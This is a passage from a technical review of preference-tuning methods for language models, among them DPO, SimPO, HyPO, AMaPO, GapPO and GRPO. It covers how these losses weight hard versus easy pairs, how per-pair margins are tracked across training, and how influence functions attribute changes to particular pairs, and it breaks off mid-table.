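In practice this works almost like a switch at the batch average. Suppose a batch has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and beta is 3, which was about the best value in the paper's tests. A pair with a margin of 1.1 then has a weight of 0.25 and a pair with a margin of 0.9 has a weight of 0.92, even though the model ranks both correctly. The formula assumes that the average is positive. If it is negative, the pairs above it receive the extra target and the worst-ranked pairs receive none.

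AMaPO scored 1.4 to 4.4 points above SimPO in the table. When Deng and colleagues removed parts of the method, the full version was best on Llama 3 8B Base. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, however, the win rate rose from 46.1% to 48.6% when they stopped setting the target to zero for well-ranked pairs, although the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 7.2 to 6.7. Moving weight away from easy pairs therefore did not clearly help the Instruct model.

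They also tested whether the tuned models assign a higher probability to the better response on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs. In its hard cases, the better response has the worse style. With Llama 3 8B Base, accuracy on these cases was 15.0% for DPO, 23.3% for SimPO and 25.4% for AMaPO, all well below the 50% expected from guessing.

HyPO (Hybrid-DPO) defines misranked pairs by the reference model instead. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, designed it for pairs whose DPO weight falls while the rejected response is still more probable. It replaces a negative reference gap with zero, which gives the weight

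$$\sigma\big(-\beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}}))\big)$$

For the earlier example pair, whose gap moved from −30 to −10, HyPO gives a weight of 0.731 instead of DPO's 0.119. Pairs with a positive reference gap keep their DPO weight, but Yuan and colleagues found a negative reference gap in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, even with a reference model already trained with SimPO. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO for HyPO.

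*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proposes a loss that also raises the weight when the reference model favours the rejected response. It subtracts a target from DPO's implicit margin:

$$\text{weight} = \sigma(\tilde\gamma - m), \qquad \tilde\gamma = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Responses to which the reference model assigns a low probability get a larger target. The formula as printed cannot work with the probabilities of whole responses because they are tiny. For the egg pair, with the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.25$, the target would be about 2.7 trillion and the weight would stay at 1 throughout training. The experiments presumably used a rescaled probability, such as an average per token.

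On Llama 3 8B Instruct, this constrained loss reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, it reached 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO. In a harsher test, the researchers started from reference models they had deliberately damaged by fine-tuning on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then tuned on the remaining pairs.

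| Share of data used to damage the reference model | DPO | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These are also length-controlled win rates, but they come from a newer judge, so they are not comparable with the figures above. During training, the share of pairs on which the model had improved over the reference but still ranked the rejected response higher fell quickly under the constrained loss, while many pairs stayed in that state under DPO. This is good evidence that extra weight on misranked pairs helps when the reference model is poor. It is weaker evidence about ordinary tuning, where nobody has trained the reference model on bad answers.

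The same researchers also tried setting negative reference gaps to zero, as HyPO does. With an undamaged reference model, this version scored 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for their constrained loss. They give no DPO result for the same model and judge, so the comparison neither confirms nor contradicts HyPO's reported gain over DPO.

MADPO (Margin-Adaptive DPO) uses a separate reward model to decide which pairs are hard. Rho first trains the reward model on the preference pairs, then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

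$$w = \frac{\sigma(c\,r)}{\sigma(r)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The factor $c$ is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for clear ones. With $r=1$ and $c=2$, the multiplier is 1.20; with $r=4$ and $c=0.5$, it is 0.90.

But MADPO strengthens close pairs only when the reward model scores the chosen response higher. If it scores the rejected response slightly higher, so that $r=-1$ and $c=2$, the multiplier drops to 0.44. When it scores the rejected response much higher, Rho sets the multiplier to 1, because the formula would otherwise give such pairs enormous weights. On a Reddit summarisation task with a 7-billion-parameter model, MADPO's net win rate was about 5% better than that of the strongest competing method at standard sampling temperatures, and 11.3% better when sampling was more random. Most of the improvement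 came from strengthening close pairs rather than weakening clear ones.

### Methods that give hard pairs less weight

The case for the opposite change is that close comparisons often have unreliable labels. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give each pair a target $\gamma_i$ that rises with the model's current margin. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma(m - \gamma_i)$$

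where $m$ is the margin from either DPO or SimPO. At each step, the method chooses the targets by balancing two goals. Each target should be one that the pair can meet, and the targets should not differ too much across the batch. Clear pairs end up with larger targets and close pairs with smaller ones.

Lowering the target for close pairs and raising it for clear ones narrows the gap between their weights, but close pairs still get more. For example, if the fixed target is 1 and the method lowers it to 0.8 for a pair with a margin of 0, that pair's weight falls from 0.73 to 0.69. If the method raises the target to 1.2 for a pair with a margin of 3, that pair's weight rises from 0.12 to 0.14. The close pair still has almost five times the weight of the clear one.

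Sun and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on pairs made from the best and worst of five sampled responses, as scored by the reward model ArmoRM. The table shows the effect of adding dynamic targets to SimPO.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.3% → 55.4% | 31.5% → 37.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.3% → 31.2% | 20.7% → 22.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.9% → 72.0% | 55.3% → 62.0% |
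| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.3% → 39.0% | 59.0% → 64.8% |

All eight results improved, but three of the four gains on AlpacaEval 2 were below 2 points. The standard error of the uncorrected win rates on that test was about 1.4 points.

*GapPO*, by Chang, Sun and colleagues, weights each pair by the gap between its recorded scores, so a pair scored 4.8 and 1.2 counts twelve times as much as one scored 3.2 and 2.9. They report that GapPO beat SimPO, IPO and two other methods on UltraFeedback with three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, though their abstract gives no figures.

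Chang and colleagues also state in their abstract that existing methods give every pair equal gradient weight. This is true of DPO only at the first step, and SimPO's weights differ even then. It would be accurate to say that these losses ignore the *score gap*.

If GapPO's factor multiplies a DPO loss, the two weightings have opposing effects. The pair with a gap of 3.6 starts with twelve times the weight of the pair with a gap of 0.3, but loses weight as its implicit margin grows. If the margin of the 0.3 pair stays at zero, the two pairs have equal weight when the margin of the 3.6 pair reaches about 3.1.

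FocalPO, the 2025 method developed in response to DPO's failure to correct misranked pairs, also puts less emphasis on those pairs. Yuan and colleagues describe it as DPO with an added factor that focuses training on correctly ranked pairs.

Label smoothing allows for wrong labels but still gives hard pairs the most weight. It assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong and mixes in the loss for the opposite label. This lowers every pair's weight by the same amount, to $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a pair with a margin of −4 keeps 90% of its DPO weight, while a pair with a margin of 2.2 keeps none. Above that margin the weight is negative, as in IPO. Label smoothing therefore tolerates some wrong labels mainly by limiting how far the model separates any pair.

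### What would settle the disagreement

AMaPO and dynamic target margins both start from SimPO and produced similar gains, although AMaPO gives hard pairs more weight and dynamic targets give them less. Both sets of experiments used UltraFeedback prompts and the Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On AlpacaEval 2, AMaPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.4 points for Llama and 2.4 for Mistral, while dynamic targets raised it by 1.1 and 1.9.

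Sun and colleagues also compared three modified versions of DPO. One, β-DPO, adjusts beta for each batch and mostly samples pairs with mid-range implicit margins, so the easiest and the most misranked pairs both appear less often. The figures are changes in length-controlled win rate, in percentage points.

| Change to DPO | Pairs that gain relative weight | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
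|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic target margins | Easy | +1.0 | +1.3 | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Label smoothing | Hard | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +1.8 |
| β-DPO | Middling | +1.4 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

Every change beat DPO on every model, so beating DPO is weak evidence that a method has chosen the right pairs. Each method also adds at least one setting to tune, and that extra tuning may explain part of the improvement.

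The methods also measure difficulty differently, so they can favor the same pair. GapPO would give the egg pair a large weight because its score gap is wide. HyPO would too, because the reference model assigns the correct answer a lower probability than the wrong one. The pair's weight would start at 0.86 under HyPO, compared with 0.5 under DPO.

A better test would fix the loss, the data and the measure of difficulty, and change only the direction of the reweighting. One run would favour hard pairs, another easy pairs, and a control would assign the same weights at random. All runs would need the same total weight per batch and several random seeds. Researchers could then repeat the test with a known share of labels flipped. If hard pairs are harmful mainly because their labels are wrong, the advantage of favouring easy pairs should grow as more labels are flipped. If hard pairs are useful,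 favouring them should give better results on clean labels, with the benefit shrinking as the noise increases.

Sun and colleagues ran part of this test by flipping 10% and 20% of the labels for Mistral 7B. Averaged over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, dynamic targets beat plain SimPO by 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20% flipped. Because the advantage was no larger with noisy labels than with the original ones, this is some evidence that resistance to wrong labels is not the main source of the gain, although differences this small could be chance.

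### Reinforcement learning with groups of answers

In reinforcement learning, the difficulty of a prompt can decide whether it produces any gradient at all. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt, gives each a reward, and compares it with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all the rewards are equal, every numerator is zero, so the prompt contributes no reward gradient in that step, whether all the answers were right or all were wrong. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero in this case.

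For rewards of 1 or 0 and a group of 16, the chance of this depends on how often the model succeeds.

| Chance that one answer is correct | Chance that all 16 rewards are equal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 99% | 85% |

A very hard prompt in GRPO therefore usually contributes no gradient, but a rare correct answer has a strong effect. If one answer out of 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.9, while each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.26. A hard pair in DPO keeps its weight without the model having to produce a correct answer, because the dataset always supplies a chosen response, even one that the model would almost never write.

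Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, measured how gradients vary with problem difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using 16 answers per prompt. They then grouped the problems by the trained model's accuracy, dropped those it never solved, and trained a new model on each group. The models trained on easier groups had larger gradient norms (the gradient's length) and improved faster.

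Silent prompts would produce this pattern because they add nothing to the batch average. Nguyen and colleagues instead emphasise that training leaves the model's internal representations nearly unchanged, which favours problems it can already handle. Their measure of difficulty may also exaggerate the result. They sorted the problems by accuracy *after* a first round of training, so the problems on which GRPO had improved the model most were more likely to count as easy.

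Large gradients did not give the best results on every measure. The next table shows the share of test problems that the model, after 512 training steps, solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

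Of the three training runs, the one that used only hard problems scored highest on all three tests, but it barely beat the original model on two and fell slightly below it on the third. When Nguyen and colleagues extended this run to 2,048 steps, the model solved more of the problems that the original model had failed, but it began failing some easier ones, and its overall score fell. A second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, also did better when trained only on hard problems than on the full set, though it scored below its original version on two of the three tests. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

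The rewards in these experiments came from checking final answers to mathematical problems, not from preferences. A hard problem still has a definite correct answer, whereas a hard preference pair may contain two equally good responses or be mislabelled. The result therefore gives little guidance on whether a preference loss should favour its hard pairs.

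## What do per-pair margins show about what the model learned?

A pair's gradient weight measures how strongly it influences the model's update at one moment of training. To see what training achieved, researchers record each pair's margin at several points and compare the values. The average margin can hide many of these changes, because a large gain on a few pairs can outweigh small losses on many others.

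### How to track margins

The procedure needs a fixed set of pairs held out of training. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), the researcher computes the log-probabilities of both responses in every pair and records the margin. The model generates no text, so sampling adds no randomness. The researcher then sorts the pairs into quartiles by their margin at the starting checkpoint and calculates the average change in margin for each quartile by a later checkpoint.

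Suppose the margins of four pairs change by +3.0, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.5. The average rises by 0.5, although three of the four pairs got worse. Reporting the share of pairs that improved, here 25%, makes this visible. Margin quartiles also show whether the declines were in pairs the model had already separated well or in pairs it had barely separated.

Implicit margins are comparable between checkpoints only if the reference model stays the same, whereas policy margins always are.

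### Tuning on one objective and then another

Bhandari and colleagues tracked margins to find out what happens to learned preferences when a model trains on new ones. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO in two stages, each with its own objective, and repeated the experiment with the stages in the opposite order. They trained only an adapter, a set of added parameters about 1% of the size of the model, and left the original parameters alone. There were four settings:

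- HH-RLHF, with helpfulness and harmlessness pairs built from largely different prompts.
- HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate ratings for several qualities of a response, from which they took coherence and verbosity.
- PKU-SafeRLHF, with helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. Many of the harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe response.
- UltraFeedback, with instruction-following and honesty, which mostly reward the same responses.

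The table shows the average change in the policy margin per token during the second stage, measured on held-out pairs for the *first* objective. A positive number means the chosen response gained on the rejected one. The quartiles group pairs by their margin at the end of the first stage.

| Dataset | First → second objective | Hardest quartile | Second | Third | Easiest quartile | Pairs that improved |
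|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless → helpful | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 | 47.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful → harmless | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 | 39.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity → coherence | −0.011 | +0.005 | +0.016 | +0.083 | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence → verbosity | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 | 43.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless → helpful | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 | 71.8% |
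| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful → harmless | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.064 | 51.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions → honesty | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 | 80.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty → instructions | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 | 78.3% |

Margins in the easiest quartile changed the most in six of the eight runs. They rose in five of those runs and fell in the sixth, where harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF. Scaling may explain part of this. If training increased every margin by 10%, a pair with a margin of 2 would gain 0.2 and a pair with a margin of 0.2 would gain 0.02.

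Sorting pairs by their starting margin can also create a pattern by itself. Some pairs start in the top or bottom quartile partly because of chance variation in one training run, and their margins tend to move back toward the average afterwards. This could explain why the hardest quartile of coherence pairs gained and the easiest lost. It cannot explain the UltraFeedback results, which show the opposite pattern. Bhandari and colleagues used a single random seed, so they could not measure the size of this effect.

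The mean margin can also be misleading. For the coherence pairs it rose by 0.004, yet about 240 of the 422 pairs did not improve. The discrepancy was larger in PKU-SafeRLHF when harmlessness training followed helpfulness training. The mean implicit margin of the helpfulness pairs nearly doubled, from 0.622 to 1.230, while accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive implicit margin, fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. Some pairs must have gained a great deal while others dropped below zero. Bhandari and colleagues consider the fall in accuracy the clearer evidence and conclude that helpfulness got worse.

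Whether a pair's margin appears to rise or fall during training can depend on which margin is used. When coherence training followed verbosity training, the mean implicit margin of the verbosity pairs fell from 4.048 to 3.776, but the per-token policy margin rose in 60.9% of them. Length is a likely reason, because the implicit margin sums over every token and the chosen response in a verbosity pair is the more detailed one. Suppose the log-probability of a 400-token chosen response falls by 0.02 nats per token and that of a 100-token rejected response falls by 0.03. The per-token margin rises by 0.01 nats, but the gap between the total log-probabilities shrinks by 5 nats.

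Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage to test whether the second worked directly against the first. The angle between them averaged between 88.4° and 90.4° in every run, which is nearly perpendicular, so direct opposition is probably not the main cause of the losses. But these gradients were averaged over batches. If the new training raised the margins of half the old pairs and lowered the rest, the two effects would cancel in the average and the angle would still be close to 90°.

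### From an average margin to a gradient weight

After the first stage, harmlessness training had produced a mean implicit margin of 14.07 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.925 on HH-RLHF. Both runs made one pass over at most 9,000 pairs with a beta of 0.3. The accuracy in the table is the share of held-out pairs with a positive implicit margin.

| Dataset | Mean implicit margin | Mean growth in log-probability gap | Gradient weight at the mean margin | Accuracy |
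|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 14.07 | 47 nats | 0.0000008 | 95.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.925 | 3.1 nats | 0.284 | 67.0% |

A pair with a margin of 14.07, the PKU-SafeRLHF average, has less than a millionth of the maximum weight, and a pair with a margin of 0.925 has about 370,000 times as much. But the average weight across PKU-SafeRLHF pairs is at least 0.022, which is 28,000 times the weight at the average margin. This is because accuracy is 95.6%, so about 4.4% of the pairs have a margin of zero or below, and each of these has a weight of at least 0.5.

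By the same reasoning, the average weight of an HH-RLHF pair is at most 0.665, because the 33% of pairs with margins below zero can have a weight of at most 1 and the other 67% at most 0.5. This is at most about 30 times the average weight of a PKU-SafeRLHF pair. These figures come from held-out pairs and would apply to training only if the first stage continued on similar data. In the second stage, the tuned model became the new reference, so every pair started again at a weight of 0.5.

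Bhandari and colleagues attribute the large PKU-SafeRLHF margins to the clear contrast between refusals and unsafe responses. Wrong labels could also have kept the HH-RLHF margins low. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) calculate in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* that if a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random, the implicit margin under DPO stops growing at $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With 10% of labels flipped, the limit is 2.2, and a limit of 0.925 would correspond to 28%. But the HH-RLHF run lasted only about 281 steps, so its margins may not have had time to grow.

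### Does the model rank the pairs correctly?

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. A pair can have a positive implicit margin even when the rejected response is still more probable.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most of the leading preference-tuned models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. On one of these datasets, four models ranked only 40–42% of pairs correctly by total probability and 53–54% by average probability per token. The total-probability figures are below 50% partly because chosen responses are usually longer, which tends to lower their total probability.

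Some of these errors would remain even after perfect training. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer the chosen response, the ideal DPO model has the gap

$$\Delta^* = \Delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

In the boiled-egg example, the reference gap was −18 and beta was 0.1. If 80% of raters preferred the correct answer, an ideal model's gap would be −4.1, so it would still give the wrong answer a higher probability. The ranking would reverse only if at least 86% preferred the correct answer. But across a range of betas, the median accuracy of an ideal model was 93–99% by total probability. The objective's limits therefore explain only a small part of the errors, and the models were far from its optimum.

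Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each, and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly by the time validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mainly because the model increased the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

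They also derived how low a pair's loss must go before its ranking reverses. If the reference model puts the rejected response $c$ nats ahead, the loss must fall to

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

The loss on the egg pair must fall below 0.15 before the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. The loss started at 0.69, and tuning on other pairs had lowered it only to 0.55. If the wrong answer had started 30 nats ahead, the loss would have to fall below 0.05.

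Later work explains how slowly training approaches such a threshold. For a single pair that trains alone, Xu and colleagues solve for the implicit margin $m$ as a function of training time $t$, which here also includes the learning rate. Starting from zero, it follows

$$e^{m} + m = \beta^2 t + 1$$

With a beta of 0.1, reversing a lead of 10 nats requires a margin of 1, and reversing a lead of 30 nats requires a margin of 3. Reversing the larger lead takes about eight times as long, because the pair's gradient weight shrinks as its margin grows.

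A model can get better at ranking two given responses while its own writing gets worse. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Once the model had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

### Which preferences does the model learn first?

DPO learns a preference faster when the examples on its two sides are easier to tell apart. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, studied this with a simple task in which Llama 2 7B had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say a given statement. Each persona, such as "agreeableness", had 500 statements that fitted it and 500 that did not. Every example had the same two possible responses, so only the statements varied.

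Im and Li define distinguishability as the distance between the model's average internal representation of statements that call for "Yes" and its average for statements that call for "No". Across five personas, the training loss fell faster for the more distinguishable ones, whether Im and Li trained only the last layer or the whole model. Mistral 7B gave similar results.

Their theory describes the first step when a model learns several behaviours together. Let $b_i$ be the difference between the two averages for behaviour $i$. The first update points along $\bar b$, the mean of all the $b_i$, and the progress on each behaviour is proportional to $\bar b \cdot b_i$. If two behaviours have perpendicular differences of lengths 4 and 1, the first makes 16 times as much progress as the second, because the length of each difference enters twice, once through $\bar b$ and once through the dot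 product with $b_i$. All pairs still have a weight of one half at this step, so the advantage does not come from the weights.

A preference that a model learns quickly can still be easy to reverse. When Im and Li reversed the labels and trained again, models already trained with DPO learned the reversed preference faster than the original model did. DPO had pushed the two groups of statements further apart, which made them easier to separate whichever group was labeled as preferred.

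This kind of distinguishability describes a whole group of prompts, so it differs from a wide score gap between two responses. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tests score gaps more directly by comparing learning from original scores with learning from scores that keep the same order but are equally spaced. For example, four responses to a prompt would get −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, however close their original scores were. Equal spacing led to much more accurate rankings, especially with little data. The improvement was largest for the pairs with the smallest gaps, so a small gap can itself make a pair hard to learn.

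The size of a learned margin is a poor guide to how much better the chosen response is. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), 3-billion-parameter models trained with three variants of DPO ordered 71–72% of synthetic test pairs correctly, but the correlation between their margins and the true ones was only 0.29 to 0.35. It was only 0.34 even for one variant that received the true margins during training.

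### Do the measures of difficulty agree?

Measures that come from DPO training agree well with each other, but they agree poorly with the scores of an outside judge.

| What the researchers compared | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Learned step in different runs and models | Consistent order | Gao and colleagues |
| Learned step and validation loss | Correlation of 0.92–0.93 | Gao and colleagues |
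| Implicit margins from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters | Strong | *Less is More* |
| Implicit margin and outside score gap | Weak | *Less is More* |
| Prompt difficulty for two language models | Correlation of 0.68 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Prompt difficulty under different reward models | Similar | Xiao and colleagues |

The order in which models learn pairs is the best evidence that a pair's difficulty isn't specific to one run. Gao and colleagues followed 300 test pairs through 40 runs, using four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten different samples of the training data for each. Across runs, the models tended to learn the same pairs early and the same pairs late. All the runs used DPO and drew on one dataset, so the order may partly reflect what is common in that dataset.

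Learned step and validation loss both depend on a pair's implicit margin under a model tuned on other pairs, which makes their close match less surprising. The match does not show that people would find the same pairs difficult.

Scores from an outside reward model give different information from implicit margins. On UltraFeedback, *Less is More* found that pairs with large positive implicit margins had outside score gaps ranging from large and positive to strongly negative, where the outside model clearly preferred the rejected response. Pairs with large positive outside gaps had implicit margins that varied in the same way. The "hard" pairs in a dataset can therefore be largely different under the two measures, and a study that removes one set may leave most of the other in place.

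Strong disagreement between the reward model and the language model can be a sign of wrong labels. Huang and colleagues selected two sets of pairs and asked GPT-4 to check the reward model's labels. For the first set, they favoured pairs that the reward model separated widely but the language model ranked in the opposite order. For the second, they favoured pairs whose two responses the language model scored about equally. GPT-4 agreed with the labels noticeably more often in the second set.

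Some apparent conflicts come from the selection rules, not the measures. Huang and colleagues give an example of a pair with a large score gap and a large implicit margin, so it is easy by both measures. A rule that keeps pairs with wide score gaps would select it, while a rule that keeps pairs with small implicit margins would reject it.

Prompt difficulty carries over fairly well from one model to another. When Xiao and colleagues ranked about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts by difficulty for two language models, more than 9,000 fell into the hardest quarter for both, compared with about 3,800 expected if the rankings were unrelated. They also report that reward models trained on different data and with different losses gave similar assessments.

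Score gaps seem to carry over between reward models less well than prompt difficulty does. *Less is More* took pairs that one strong reward model had separated as widely as possible and rescored them with another that performs about as well on RewardBench. Many of the pairs were ambiguous by the second model's scores. Prompt difficulty probably carries over better because it is the mean of ten scores, while a score gap is the difference between just two.

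### Other pairs also move the margin

A pair's margin can rise or fall because of training on other pairs, since all pairs share the model's parameters. Xu and colleagues write the change as a sum over the whole training set. For plain gradient descent with very small steps, the policy margin of pair $j$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\Delta_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-m_i)\; d_j\cdot d_i$$

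where $N$ is the number of training pairs, and $m_i$ and $d_i$ are again the implicit margin and the gradient difference of pair $i$. The product $d_j \cdot d_i$ is positive if training on pair $i$ also helps pair $j$, and negative if it hurts.

Suppose pair $j$ has a weight of 0.1 and a gradient difference of length 50. Its own term in the sum is $0.1 \times 50^2 = 250$. If 1,000 other pairs each have a weight of 0.5 and a gradient difference whose dot product with that of pair $j$ is −2, they contribute −1,000, so the margin of pair $j$ falls even though its own gradient pushes it up.

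These effects are large in practice. Xu and colleagues could match the single-pair formula to the average margins in full training runs only by replacing beta with a fitted value between about a quarter and a half of the actual one. They attribute the difference to interactions between pairs.

Any change in a held-out pair's margin comes from training on other pairs. In the second stage of Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on none of the pairs for the first objective, yet up to 81% of that objective's held-out margins rose. Tracking margins can show which pairs changed, but finding out which training pairs caused the change requires other tools, such as influence functions. An easy pair may have a wide margin because the model learned the same distinction from hundreds of similar pairs, so removing that pair from the training data would change very little. Training on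 a hard pair may change how the model handles many other prompts, even if the pair's own margin stays low throughout.

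## How can a change in the model be traced to particular pairs?

The most direct way to find out what a pair did to the model is to train again without it and compare the results. This is leave-one-out retraining. If $Q$ measures performance on held-out data and $\theta_D$ is the set of parameters that training on dataset $D$ produces, the effect of pair $i$ is

$$Q(\theta_D) - Q(\theta_{D \setminus i})$$

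where $D \setminus i$ is the dataset without that pair. A dataset of 61,000 pairs would need 61,001 training runs. The effect of a single pair would also be so small that ordinary variation between runs could hide it. In practice, researchers retrain only after removing a large group of pairs, and they choose the group with a cheaper estimate, such as an influence function.

### From retraining to a dot product

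An influence function replaces deleting a pair with slightly changing its weight in the loss. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, set out the standard derivation. With $N$ training pairs, each has a weight of $1/N$ in the average loss. Suppose pair $i$ gets an extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

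Setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes the pair. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero whatever the value of $\epsilon$. Differentiating that condition at $\epsilon = 0$ shows how the trained parameters respond:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Following this rate from 0 to $-1/N$ moves the parameters by $\tfrac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$. The loss on a set of validation pairs then changes by approximately

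$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

A positive value means that removing the pair would raise the validation loss, so the pair was helpful.

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion rows and columns, so many studies replace it with the identity matrix, which is equivalent to assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction. Apart from a constant, this leaves the dot product of the gradients of the pair's loss and the validation loss. This dot product also estimates how much one small training step on the pair alone would lower the validation loss.

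Gradient dot products can accurately estimate the effect of a single training step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, used them to predict how one DPO update would change the model's loss on a set of target responses. Across checkpoints, the squared correlation between the predicted and actual changes was close to 1. The effect of a whole training run is harder to predict because the gradients change at every step.

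Under DPO, the gradient of a pair is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,d$, where $m$ is its implicit margin and $d$ is the difference between the gradients of its two responses. Substituting this for both the training pair and the validation pairs cancels the minus signs:

$$\text{influence}_i = \beta\,\sigma(-m_i)\,(d_i \cdot v), \qquad v = \frac{\beta}{|V|}\sum_{j \in V} \sigma(-m_j)\,d_j$$

Here $V$ is the validation set and $v$ is the direction in which its pairs, on average, would push the model. Validation pairs also have gradient weights, so those that the model already separates widely barely affect $v$, while mislabelled ones may get almost full weight.

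A model with only two parameters shows how size and direction combine. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the validation direction $v$ is (1, 0).

| Pair | Weight | Gradient difference $d$ | Length of gradient | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | (0, 50) | 4.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | (10, 5) | 0.11 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.9 | (−4, 3) | 0.45 | −0.36 |

Pair A has the longest gradient but no influence, because its gradient is at a right angle to the validation direction. For example, the pair might teach the model a warmer tone when the validation pairs test only arithmetic. The model would change a great deal, but the validation loss would stay the same. Pair B is the only helpful pair of the three, even though its gradient is about 40 times shorter than A's.

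Because gradients add up, researchers can calculate the effects of the chosen and rejected responses separately. Wang and colleagues did this for Pythia 2.8B trained on UltraFeedback, using the final model's responses to held-out prompts as the target. On UltraFeedback prompts, mainly the chosen responses moved the model towards its final behaviour. On helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, the chosen responses moved the model towards that behaviour early in training while the rejected ones moved it away, and these effects later reversed.

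### Three bands of influence

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that keeping the pairs with the highest influence can backfire. They drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback and ran five passes of DPO on Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, both already trained with SFT. After each pass, they computed the influence of every training pair, sorted the pairs by influence into three equal bands, and continued training from that checkpoint on each band separately.

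| Training band | DPO loss on test pairs | Average implicit margin on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Small influence | Rose | Fell below zero |
| Medium influence | Fell steadily | Rose |
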